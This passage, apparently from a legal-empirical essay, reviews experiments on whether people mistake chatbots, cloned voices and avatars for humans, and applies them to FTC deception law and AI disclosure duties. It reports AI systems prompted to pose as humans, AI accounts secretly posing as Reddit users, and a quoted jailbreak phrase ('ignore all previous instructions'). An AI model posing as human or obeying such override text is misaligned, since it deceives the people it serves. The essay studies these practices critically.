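| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges usually rejected ELIZA, one of the baselines, so they were not simply guessing. Some of those who chose it did so because it didn't fit their idea of an AI. "I don't think AI would be so rude", one explained. Similar reasoning may explain why judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human over real people. Unlike the human witnesses, it had been told to play an introverted teenager who used slang. Judges compare each witness with their own picture of humans and machines, and this persona fitted their picture of a human better than many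 actual participants did.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. Even so, more than two-thirds of the time they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human.

Most judges asked questions that helped them little. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included tests of knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the model's prompt. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because models are trained on so much text about both. Jones and Bergen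 caution that the bizarre messages and jailbreaks may not have caused the higher accuracy, since more skilful judges may have been more likely to use them.

In 19% of games, the judge asked the witness directly whether it was human. The models had been told to pass as human, so the answer was little help. A customer who asked a business's bot the same question would learn that it was an AI if the bot answered honestly.

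To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Judges identified GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% when the models had the persona prompt, compared with 17% for ELIZA. The extra time did not make the language models easier to spot.

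### Newer models and other languages

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected an AI to do worse at passing as human in Finnish, because little of the text that models learn from is in Finnish and the spoken language is quite unlike the written one. In May 2026 they tested GPT-5.2, the newest model available on their university's system. Each judge wrote questions, received one answer from a human and one from the AI, and decided which was which after at least three exchanges. Of the 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. These results give no sign that the judges could tell the two apart, though a test with so few judges could have missed a modest ability to do so.

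The Finnish judges trusted linguistic cues most, but they were wrong more often than right when they relied on them. Half of the judges began by looking at language, and many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings, or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

A much larger experiment suggests that AI is getting harder to tell from a human. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by one human and one AI answer to a question about the story. Some people had to pick out the AI's answer and others the human's. On a measure of sensitivity where zero means no ability to tell the answers apart, people shown GPT-4's answers scored 1.36 when looking for the AI and 1.10 when looking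 for the human. With GPT-5's answers, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still separate human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4's. GPT-5 itself, acting as judge, scored about 2 on the sensitivity measure. People had relied mainly on length to spot GPT-4, whose answers ran long, but GPT-5's answers largely did not. People made little use of the remaining differences, such as those in punctuation.

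### Group chats and online discussions

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 people and 19 AI agents met in anonymous chat rooms. Each room held four participants, who talked for three minutes about whatever they liked and then marked which of the others were human. Nobody knew how many humans were in a room. Overall accuracy was 0.721 for the human judges and 0.469 for the AI agents.

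The human score of 0.721 calls for caution, even though it is far above the 0.125 that Di Maio and colleagues give for guessing, which assumes that a judge has to label all three other participants correctly. People identified about 66% of the humans, but only half of the participants they marked as human were human. If the 0.721 counts individual labels instead of complete answers, a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored the same, because people mistook as many AIs for humans as they correctly identified humans. The sample was also small and unusual, with 13 of the 17 people working or studying in computing.

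In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B imitate real Reddit conversations, matching their structure and approximate length in words. Participants read each real conversation beside an imitation, without joining in, and picked the real one 61% of the time. The results cover 1,205 judgments from 203 participants who passed attention checks. GPT-4o's imitations were easier to spot than Llama's, with 66% correct against 56%. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge than short ones.

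The most successful readers said that the AI discussions lacked sarcasm and humour, or were too formal and polite. Some also complained that the AI comments were too long, even though they were as long as the human ones on average. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the AI comments conveyed less in the same number of words.

### Why the results differ

How often an AI passes as human depends heavily on its prompt. The evidence is strong because Jones and Bergen assigned prompts at random, and GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when it was given a persona. The gap was larger for GPT-4o, though the figures come from two experiments with different designs. It passed as human in 77% of two-party conversations with a persona, but judges picked it as the human in only 21% of three-party games with the basic prompt. Some researchers have used prompts that probably made the AI easier to catch.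 *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) instructed GPT-4 Turbo to answer "in formal language" and in no more than two sentences.

Message length also gives AIs away unless researchers control it. In the Turing Hotel, humans wrote an average of 5.3 words per message, and the AIs wrote more than three times as many. The AIs also sent about three and a half times as many messages each and made half as many spelling mistakes. In Finland, by contrast, Segersven and Henttonen told the model to match the length of the human's answer.

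The number of speakers changes the task. A judge in a three-party test knows that exactly one partner is human and can ask both the same question. In a group, the judge must follow several speakers at once and may not get an answer from any of them, while a reader of a finished discussion can't ask anything. But groups also give an AI more chances to behave oddly, for example by talking too much. The Turing Hotel used small, freely downloadable models, so its higher accuracy may be due more to the models than to the group setting.

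The most successful AIs in these experiments sounded like bored teenagers, whereas businesses generally want customer-service bots to be clear, polite and helpful. Such bots are therefore closer to the AIs given the basic prompt than to those given the persona. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. But a company that wants its bot to pass as a person can make it do so with a page of instructions.

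### Synthetic and cloned voices

Most voice experiments ask people to listen to short recordings and say whether each is real. Many find that listeners are right 60% to 80% of the time, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that in one of the larger studies, 529 speakers of English or Mandarin classified 73% of recordings correctly.

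Newer AI voices can be harder to tell from human ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a commercial service to clone 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty British listeners found that the clones could sound as real as the human recordings, but not more real. The researchers removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real people sound a little less human. Listeners may judge differently when a voice suits its task. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of recorded mindfulness exercises, reports that listeners tended to mistake unlabelled AI voices for human ones, and suggests that a calm synthetic voice suits that material well.

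Two small experiments from 2026 found that listeners did worse than chance. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. The participants detected fully synthetic speech less often than they would have by guessing. Yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign of synthetic speech.

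In the other experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), two American men and two AI voices read the same scam-call scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, each 10 to 15 seconds long. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, though the exact percentage means little with so few listeners and voices. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written "uh" and "um" into every script. Google had also used filler words in Duplex, and these results suggest that people still treat hesitation as a sign of a human.

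### Copies of a particular person

A voice clone can mislead people about both who is speaking and whether the speaker is human. In a study of clones of more than 200 speakers, listeners thought the clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a recording was real or AI-generated only about 60% of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

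Imitating somebody in writing may be harder if the judge knows them well. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built an AI to imitate one researcher, using ten years of that person's private messages, and tested it on 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. When judges chatted with both the researcher and the AI, they picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When the AI competed against a friend imitating the researcher, judges picked the AI in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also barred judges from asking about shared memories, which a suspicious friend would ask about first. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which AI imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

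In a game called DoppelBot, teams of three to five school pupils joined a chat with an AI double of each player. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reports that pupils easily recognised their own double, because it claimed to be them, but found the others harder to spot.

### Phone agents and video avatars

Reading a sentence aloud is easier for a machine than holding a conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, in *Human or Machine?*. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded short conversations with the systems in a studio, and 397 other people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. The listeners took the AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and recognised real humans 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

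The systems understood the conversation and stayed on topic nearly as well as people did. Listeners could identify them by their rhythm and intonation, their lack of hesitation, and their flat or exaggerated emotion. Li and colleagues made the task harder in some respects by evening out the pauses between speakers and discarding conversations in which the AI revealed itself. But the listeners only overheard the conversations, and they finished judging them by September 2025, so speech systems have had over a year to improve since then.

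These recordings are the closest evidence on whether staff at a restaurant or hair salon would recognize an AI caller. On a live call, though, the person who answers can interrupt or ask an unexpected question, which should make an AI easier to detect. But they may also be busy, on a noisy line and thinking about the booking. Bhatti and colleagues point out that experiments with automated scam callers have measured whether the callers extract private information, which they often do, but not whether people believe the callers are human. Strauss grew suspicious of his caller and the receptionist in the Duplex demonstration did not, but two cases can't show how often each outcome occurs.

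Video avatars have been much less convincing. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paid 200 people to join a video call without telling them they would be talking to an AI. The avatars had instructions to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within 10 seconds that it was an AI, and another 13% said within 30 seconds. Only 1% said they never realised. Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, the voice and facial expressions as giveaways. The avatars also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, whereas people in conversation usually take about a quarter of a second.

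The question may have inflated these figures. People had to say how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI, so they learned the answer from the question, and few people like to admit being fooled. Even so, the avatars were probably easy to spot. Some ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent language model than any in the text experiments above, which suggests that a better language model does not help much when the face moves strangely.

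### People who have not been warned

Almost every judge in these experiments knew that an AI might be present. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* explains that Jones and Bergen's judges knew one of their two partners was an AI and only had to work out which. A customer who opens a chat window on a shop's website has no such warning, is thinking about a purchase or a refund, and has no reason to send nonsense messages to test whether the other party is human.

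Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, to test how persuasive the comments were. The accounts posed as ordinary users, some with invented histories, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in 2025, it drew widespread criticism, and the researchers decided not to publish.

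The experiment shows that AI-written comments can circulate for months in a community that bans them without anyone openly objecting. Nobody asked readers who they thought had written the comments, so the experiment doesn't give a misidentification rate. Readers who said nothing may have had doubts or may never have thought about it. The experiment also didn't test whether questioning the accounts would have exposed them as AI. A written argument on a forum is also much easier to imitate than a conversation about somebody's order.

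Warning people that they may be dealing with an AI may make them look harder for clues, which would improve their accuracy, or it may make them readier to call anything a machine, which would catch more AIs but also misidentify more humans. Erscoi and Kinnunen varied how they framed their task, the mood they put listeners in and the labels on the recordings, and found that none of these had an overall effect on accuracy. But all their listeners were already trying to detect synthetic speech, so the result doesn't show what happens when people first become suspicious. A better test would have warned and unwarned customers deal with the same bot, then ask both groups a neutral question about whom they had dealt with.

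Researchers have not yet run such a test, but laboratory figures probably understate how often a convincing AI would fool people who suspect nothing. They are a poor guide to how often an unconvincing AI would do so. Barrington's participants had no warning either, and nearly all of them said they noticed the AI. In a 2026 experiment on persuasion, nearly everyone recognised an unlabelled chatbot. An AI that is not designed to pass as human may be obvious to most people, with or without a warning.

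### Humans mistaken for AI

People also mistake humans for machines. In the two-party test of GPT-4, judges did this with a third of the humans. Li's listeners did so 13% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese. Most of Bhatti's listeners misjudged five of the eight human recordings, possibly in part because the speakers were reading from a script. Participants in the Turing Hotel failed to recognise about a third of the humans.

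Customers who learn to doubt every friendly message will catch more bots, but they will also doubt real employees, especially those who write formally or speak flatly. If businesses obeyed a disclosure rule, customers would miss fewer bots and doubt fewer employees, because the absence of a notice would suggest that they were dealing with a person.

### Practice and training

The evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI helps people tell it from a human. Among Li's listeners, those most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar, and younger people did better than older ones. In Zhao's experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers but no better at identifying the human's, and chatbot use made no difference with GPT-4. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use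 consistently helped. These studies all compare different kinds of people, so they can't show that practice caused the better results.

Training has had modest effects on detection. In the large English and Mandarin study, listeners who heard examples of synthetic speech beforehand performed only slightly better. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites other work in which training sessions helped but an education in computing did not.

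Training also goes out of date. Someone who had learned to spot GPT-4 by its long answers would have lost their best clue with GPT-5, and someone who trusted slang or a missing comma would have done badly in Finland. The jailbreaks that worked for Jones and Bergen's judges exploit how language models handle instructions, so they may work for longer than clues of style, at least until developers make models more resistant. But few customers are likely to try a jailbreak on a sales assistant unless they already suspect it is a machine.

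## From detection rates to a legal finding of deception

If the FTC sued the mattress shop, whose customers weren't told that its sales assistant, Emma, was an AI, it would have to show that they were likely to believe Emma was human and that this belief was reasonable. The experiment in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time would not show this by itself. That rate is several times the 10 to 15% that has been enough in past deception cases, but the judges were volunteers who had five minutes to question a stranger and knew it might be a machine.

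### From a test score to a share of customers

If 1,000 customers chat with Emma and 200 take it for an employee, the misidentification rate is 20%. An expert who wanted to turn an experimental score into a figure of this kind would have to make several changes:

- The score has to count people who believed that the AI was human, as two-party scores do and three-party scores do not.
- The participants have to resemble the shop's customers, who may be older than the judges or less used to chatbots.
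- They have to begin with a customer's expectations, which differ from those of a judge in an experiment.
- The expert has to subtract background error, for example from people who would answer "human" even after seeing a clear notice.

If 50 of Emma's 1,000 customers would have called it human even with a notice, the net figure falls from 20% to 15%. The next question is whether the mistake was reasonable. The FTC applies this test to the consumer's interpretation, so the answer would probably be the same for all 150 remaining customers. Materiality is a separate requirement, which no detection experiment addresses.

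Because a finding of deception requires only a small share of customers to be misled, a business gains little by showing that most people can spot its bot. If 85% of customers recognise it, the other 15% may still be enough. Some of the speech systems in the 2025 recordings would reach the required share, since up to 31% of listeners took them for human, but the video avatars would not. A European judge would probably require a much higher share of people to be misled.

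### What people expect beforehand

Experimenters usually tell judges how likely they are to meet a machine, but a customer has to guess the odds from the setting.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much this guess matters. It combines what somebody believed beforehand, called the prior, with the cues they notice, such as an oddly polished sentence or an instant reply:

P(AI | cues) = P(cues | AI) × P(AI) ÷ [P(cues | AI) × P(AI) + P(cues | human) × P(human)]

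Here P(AI) is the prior probability that the other party is an AI, and P(AI | cues) is the probability after accounting for the cues. Odds are often easier to work with. The odds after the conversation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely an AI is to produce the cues as a human is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the cues are three times as likely to appear in an AI's messages as in a person's. Someone who contacts a company's help desk may start out thinking there is a 90% chance of getting a bot, or odds of 9 to 1. The cues raise those odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. Someone on a dating site may start at 10%, or 1 to 9, and the cues raise those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Both have read the same messages and reasoned correctly, but the first concludes that the sender is a bot and the second that it is probably a person.

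Two real experiments show a similar contrast. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot in an online survey in July 2026. They told the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and to hide that aim. About a third of participants saw no label, yet 98 to 99% of this group said, when asked whom they had talked to, that it was an AI chatbot. By contrast, no user openly suspected AI on the Reddit forum where Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments. The forum banned such content, which gave readers reason to expect people. Expectations may not explain the whole difference, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think their chatbot's polished style probably gave it away.

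A three-party score does not convert into a misidentification rate, because that rate also depends on how readily customers accept anyone as human. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 36% of its games. If, as psychologists often assume, how human a partner seems varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for people and for the AI, then a 36% win rate means that real people seemed more human by about half a standard deviation on average. Trusting customers who would accept 95% of real employees as human would also accept this AI 87% of the time, while wary customers who would accept only 20% of real employees would accept the AI 9% of the time. The same score is therefore consistent with either a clear case of deception or a rate below any that has clearly been enough for a finding of deception.

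### Better imitation and growing suspicion

AI systems are becoming better at imitating people. Jones and Bergen (2025) note in the first version of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90% of the time, whereas GPT-4.5 with a persona was judged to be the human in most games. In terms of Bayes' rule, the cues are becoming less informative. People are also meeting chatbots in more places and have more reason to expect them, which raises the prior. The table shows how the two trends interact, again with invented numbers.

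| Belief beforehand that it is an AI | After cues 10 times likelier from an AI | After cues 3 times likelier from an AI | After cues equally likely from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (dating site) | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% (help desk) | 99% | 96% | 90% |

People can recognize a clumsy bot in almost any setting, and even the dating-site user ends up slightly inclined to think it is a machine. If the imitation is perfect, the conversation doesn't change what people believed at the start. As AI improves, the misidentification rate therefore depends less on the bot and more on the setting.

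If a law requires disclosure only when a reasonable person would be misled, its reach depends on whether AI imitation improves faster than people's suspicion grows. If imitation improves faster, enough customers will be mistaken in most settings to trigger the duty. Businesses could seldom rely on being exempt, so the conditional duty would work much like an unconditional one. If suspicion grows faster, people will come to assume that every chat window and unknown caller is software. Few would then mistake an AI for a human, and the duty would apply almost nowhere.

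Customers in that suspicious world would not necessarily be better informed. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that Emma is human has no false belief for a notice to correct, but may still want to know. A duty to disclose that applies only when people hold a false belief would not help those who are unsure.

Because the American test depends on the share of customers misled, the spread of their expectations also matters as much as the average. Suppose 880 of Emma's 1,000 customers are nearly certain beforehand that a shop's chat window is a bot, while the other 120 seldom shop online and put the chance at 10%. If an AI is three times as likely as a human to produce the cues, those 120 will still think Emma is probably human. Customers on average strongly suspect a bot, but 12% are wrong, which is within the range of past cases. Growing familiarity with bots would protect the business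 only once it reached nearly everyone.

When businesses obey disclosure laws, however, people may come to assume that an unlabelled chat is with a person. An unlabelled bot will then mislead more people than it would if nobody used labels. A court that exempted businesses from disclosure because the public had become suspicious might therefore weaken the best reason people have to believe that an unlabelled chat is with a person.

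The balance between the two trends probably varies by setting. In online surveys, suspicion already seems to be the stronger trend. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly 30% of the participants who saw no label remembered seeing one. There is less reason to think that people who answer the phone or chat on dating sites have become as wary.

### Whether "reasonable" describes people or judges them

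The 120 mistaken customers count against the shop only if their belief was reasonable. A reasonable belief can mean one that people commonly hold in the circumstances (the descriptive reading) or one that they ought to hold, or at least are entitled to hold (the normative reading).

American consumer law considers both how reasonably people interpret an advertisement and how many of them are misled. In the case about the "invisible" swimming aid, the FTC said an advertiser was not liable if its words would be "unreasonably misunderstood by an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience. Steptoe's *Finding Reason in the Reasonable Consumer* quotes a similar test from *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble*, a 2003 decision that guides California's courts. Under that test, an advertisement is deceptive if it could probably mislead "a significant portion" of consumers who are "acting reasonably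 in the circumstances". In a comment on food-labelling cases, Koester complains that courts picture the reasonable consumer differently, even within the same jurisdiction.

The choice of standard is clearer in other fields. Hoffman (2025) discusses a rule for ambiguous consumer contracts that relies on consumers' "reasonable expectations". The rule's official comments tie these expectations to the ordinary behaviour and perspective of people making that kind of purchase. This standard is almost purely descriptive, so a survey could provide much of the evidence needed to apply it.

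The legal scholar Kevin Tobia studied how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". In experiments reported in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia 2018), Americans recruited online estimated quantities such as hours of television a day or weeks of waiting before a criminal trial. Some gave the average amount, others the ideal and others the reasonable. The reasonable amounts should have scattered around the average if "reasonable" simply meant common, and around the ideal if it meant good.

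The amounts people judged reasonable usually fell between the average and the ideal. For the wait before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and about 10 for the legally reasonable delay. The reasonable amount was intermediate for 17 of 20 everyday quantities, and for 18 when participants imagined they were on a jury. In a larger experiment with 13 quantities from legal disputes, it was intermediate for 11, both with and without the jury framing. Among the exceptions was the number of books read in a year, for which the reasonable amount was lower than both the average and the ideal.

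Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good, and that courts should apply it that way. A court could start from ideal behaviour and relax that standard because real people fall short, start from average behaviour and correct it where the average is bad, or weigh both in every case. The evidence that averages matter is weaker for the legal quantities without the jury framing, where ideals alone predicted the reasonable amount almost as well as ideals and averages together.

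The pattern has held up in other countries. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia et al., 2025) covers 33 such questions, answered by 2,351 people in ten countries. The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, or equaled one of them, for 85 to 100% of the questions in every country except India, where the figure was 30%, about what chance would produce. If ties are excluded, the share is still above half in every country except India and Lithuania.

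Another experiment tested whether people judge reasonableness by weighing costs and benefits. As Tobia et al. describe it, Jaeger (2021) gave 99 Americans accounts of accidents and told them that either 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken a certain precaution. That percentage affected whether participants thought the defendant was negligent, but being told whether the precaution was worth its cost did not. The instructions may have encouraged this result by defining negligence as a lack of "ordinary care". If the result carries over to consumer cases, evidence that 90% of shoppers expect a bot would make the other 10% look careless.

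Baumgartner and Kneer (2023) give the main reply to Tobia in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*. They trained a computer model to separate descriptive words, such as "yellow", from words that express approval or disapproval, and applied it to Reddit comments. According to Tobia et al., the model classed 53% of the uses of "reasonable" as evaluative and only 17% as purely descriptive. The remaining 30% were like "rainy", a factual word that often has good or bad associations. Baumgartner and Kneer take this to support a normative reading and challenge the hybrid one. They also found that "ordinary", "careful" and "prudent", which judges use alongside "reasonable" when instructing juries, came out as descriptive.

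This reply seems stronger against a purely descriptive reading than against the hybrid. Calling a delay reasonable expresses approval, but the speaker may approve partly because such delays are normal. Baumgartner and Kneer say that their conclusion about the hybrid depends on how they translated it into types of word.

A more basic objection is that lay usage may not settle what a legal term means. The legal theorist Jiménez argues that lawyers and officials determine what legal concepts mean. Baumgartner and Kneer answer that juries often decide what is reasonable and that judges seldom explain the word to them. That answer works better for accident cases than for FTC cases, which commissioners and judges mostly decide. However, there is some evidence that experts think as laypeople do. In Tobia et al.'s study, 53 Polish legal experts gave intermediate answers to 85% of the questions. The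 article also describes a survey of more than 600 American law professors, in which 84% thought custom should inform judgments of reasonableness and 70% thought justice or fairness should.

This research mostly concerned amounts and conduct, and none of it examined which beliefs people consider reasonable. The reasonable consumer may also differ from the reasonable person of accident law. Heymann (2008) draws that distinction for trademark law, pointing out that the latter models how people should act. A demanding standard protects the victim in an accident case, because it applies to the defendant, but it protects the business in a deception case, because it applies to the customer. Tobia's jurors might therefore set a high standard for a careless driver but not want one for a shopper. Tobia himself warns against extending "reasonable" to new legal uses without asking what purpose the word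 serves there.

### Whether it is unreasonable not to suspect a fluent AI

On a descriptive reading, whether a mistaken belief is reasonable depends on how common it is in the setting. Most users of a dating site might mistake a fluent bot for a person, so the belief would be reasonable there. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's survey, at most 2% made that mistake, and a belief that rare starts to resemble the belief that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark.

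The normative reading requires a view of what a careful customer should do. It can't require customers to detect the imitation, because Jones and Bergen's judges usually failed to do so against GPT-4.5 with a persona, even though detection was their only task. Nobody can fairly expect a person who wants a refund to try the bizarre remarks and jailbreaks that worked best for the judges. A customer who tried them on everyone would also offend many human employees.

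It is more plausible to expect customers to remember that they may be dealing with a bot. Someone who knows that shops use bots, and still feels certain that Emma is an employee, has given too little weight to what they know. The same can't be said of someone who doesn't know that shops use bots. As Hinrichs and De Hert explain, the European Court of Justice presumes that consumers are aware only of what one can reasonably expect them to know. It also accepts that in technical markets the average consumer may be unable to understand an offer without clear information. Whether the use of sales bots is common knowledge is a factual question. It probably is for websites, and less clearly so for phone calls.

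Bayes' rule helps to separate a false belief from a careless one. The dating-site user who ends at a 25% probability of a bot is wrong to think the bot is probably human, but reasoned correctly from the evidence. If the site created the bots itself, as JDI Dating allegedly did, its users' low prior probability of meeting a bot also resulted from its concealment. It would be strange to let the site rely on their failure to guess how many of its members were fake.

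If the legal test depends on what a cautious person would predict, each business that hides its bots would give customers more reason for suspicion and make the next hidden bot easier to excuse. The descriptive reading, which looks at what customers actually suspect, has the same problem because their suspicion would rise too. A court could avoid this by asking what customers are entitled to assume about an honest business. Under that test, it is reasonable for a customer to trust a human name and photograph, even if experience suggests that they should know better.

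The hybrid view would probably excuse a customer who never tests whether the other party is human, since almost nobody does, but not one who overlooks a plain notice. That seems sensible. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, also reads the research as favouring an intermediate standard over a demanding moral one. Under an intermediate standard, failing to suspect a fluent AI is reasonable wherever people still ordinarily expect a human. The case of a shop's chat window is harder to decide, but under the FTC's rule a belief can be reasonable even if most people don't hold it.

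### What a good survey would look like

An expert could measure the misidentification rate directly instead of adjusting laboratory scores. The participants should be the shop's customers, or people who resemble them, and should not suspect that the study is about AI. The researchers could describe it as a study of online shopping, ask people to choose a mattress for a bad back, and explain the real purpose afterwards. If the invitation or consent form mentioned chatbots, participants would be more inclined to suspect one before the conversation began.

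Participants should use the real interface rather than a printed transcript, with Emma's name, photograph and typing delays, and with any existing disclosure in its usual place and size. *Deceptively Simple*, a guide by the consultancy Analysis Group to survey evidence in food-labelling cases, notes that recent decisions have emphasised the information available to consumers when they make a purchase. For a chatbot, that includes the rest of the website, which might have "our AI assistant" on one page and "talk to our team" on another.

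The survey also needs a control group, whose members use the same bot with a prominent notice that it is an AI. Those who still say they dealt with a person were not paying attention or misunderstood the question, and the expert can subtract their share from the result. Another group could see everything except the photograph, to test whether the photograph causes the mistake. The expert could also connect some participants to a real employee. If they said "human" no more often than Emma's customers did, this would show that customers could not tell the bot from an employee.

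In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of participants who saw only the AI label remembered it correctly, but 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The label itself therefore accounts for only about 68 percentage points of the 97.8%. Without a control group, the label could have seemed almost impossible to miss.

A question that gives away the answer can spoil an otherwise careful survey, as happened in the study of video avatars. A better survey would begin with an open question, such as "Who or what answered your messages?" It could then offer "a person", "an automated system", "both" and "don't know", in an order that varies between participants. The expert should report the "don't know" answers separately, because adding them to either side could decide a close case. Questions about whether the answer mattered to the customer should come last, since they reveal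 what the study is about.

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a rate that matters from one that doesn't. Suppose 15% of 400 participants say that Emma is human, against 3% of 400 in the control group. The difference is 12 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be above or below 10. With 1,600 people in each group, the interval would narrow to roughly 10 to 14 points.

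The shop's chat logs could support the survey cheaply. Customers who ask Emma how long it has worked there, or wish it a pleasant evening, may believe they are talking to an employee, though some people are polite even when they know they are talking to a machine. The logs also date from the period in dispute, which is an advantage over an expert survey done for trial two years later. By then the shop may have replaced the model behind Emma, and its customers may have become more suspicious.

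## What changes when people are told

When customers mistake a shop's bot for an employee, a court also has to decide whether the mistake affected what they did. A survey may show how many customers were mistaken, but the best evidence of the effect comes from experiments that tell some people they are dealing with an AI, hide it from others and compare how they behave. Such experiments also help lawmakers judge whether a notice prevents the harms that worry them, since it may drive away some customers without protecting those who stay.

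### Sales calls

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. The researchers varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a bot. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

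Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, had shorter calls, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The bot was just as competent either way, so Luo and colleagues attributed the difference to a subjective bias against machines. The result is still strong evidence of materiality, because the FTC takes customers' preferences into account even if they are biased.

The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the penalty for disclosure has probably shrunk. The bots followed a tight script, and few customers in 2019 had held a long conversation with a machine. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less negatively, and far more people have that experience today. Only a repeat of the experiment with a modern voice agent could show how much the penalty has changed.

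A later field experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform's voice bot phoned 11,000 randomly assigned drivers. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a bot reduced a driver's probability of responding by about 11%. Drivers probably care mostly about the job on offer, whereas a customer considering a financial product may want to trust the person recommending it.

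### Timing and wording

Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the bot later reduced the damage to sales. By then, customers had heard the offer without holding the caller's identity against it. But late disclosure is risky for an American business because of the FTC's rule on deceptive first contact.

A bot's conversational style can also offset the effect of a notice. When the truck platform added interjections and filler words to its bot's speech, drivers were over 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to say they would accept an order, and conversations were 24.9% longer. The changes still improved results when the bot disclosed that it was a bot. In experiments summarised by Católica Porto Business School, disclosure reduced trust in a firm even when its sales agent performed flawlessly. Emojis, humour and personalised language restored trust to the level found with an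 undisclosed agent.

People may dislike stilted bots more than bots as such, in which case these improvements are harmless. Or the human-like style may lead people to respond as they would to a person, despite the notice. Response rates and trust ratings can't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, a company could comply with a disclosure law while designing its bot to cancel much of the notice's effect.

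Researchers know less about how the wording of the notice affects people. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field trial, *Justification for AI Use*, in which an AI phones people to arrange appointments for a large technology company. In some calls, its introduction includes an extra sentence justifying the use of AI. The trial would test whether giving a reason makes people more willing to continue the call, which matters to businesses that have to give notice anyway.

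*The transparency dilemma* finds that people who admit to using AI in their work are trusted less, but that those exposed by somebody else are trusted even less. Similarly, a shop that says nothing about its AI adviser may lose more trust if customers learn about it from a newspaper than if the shop had told them itself.

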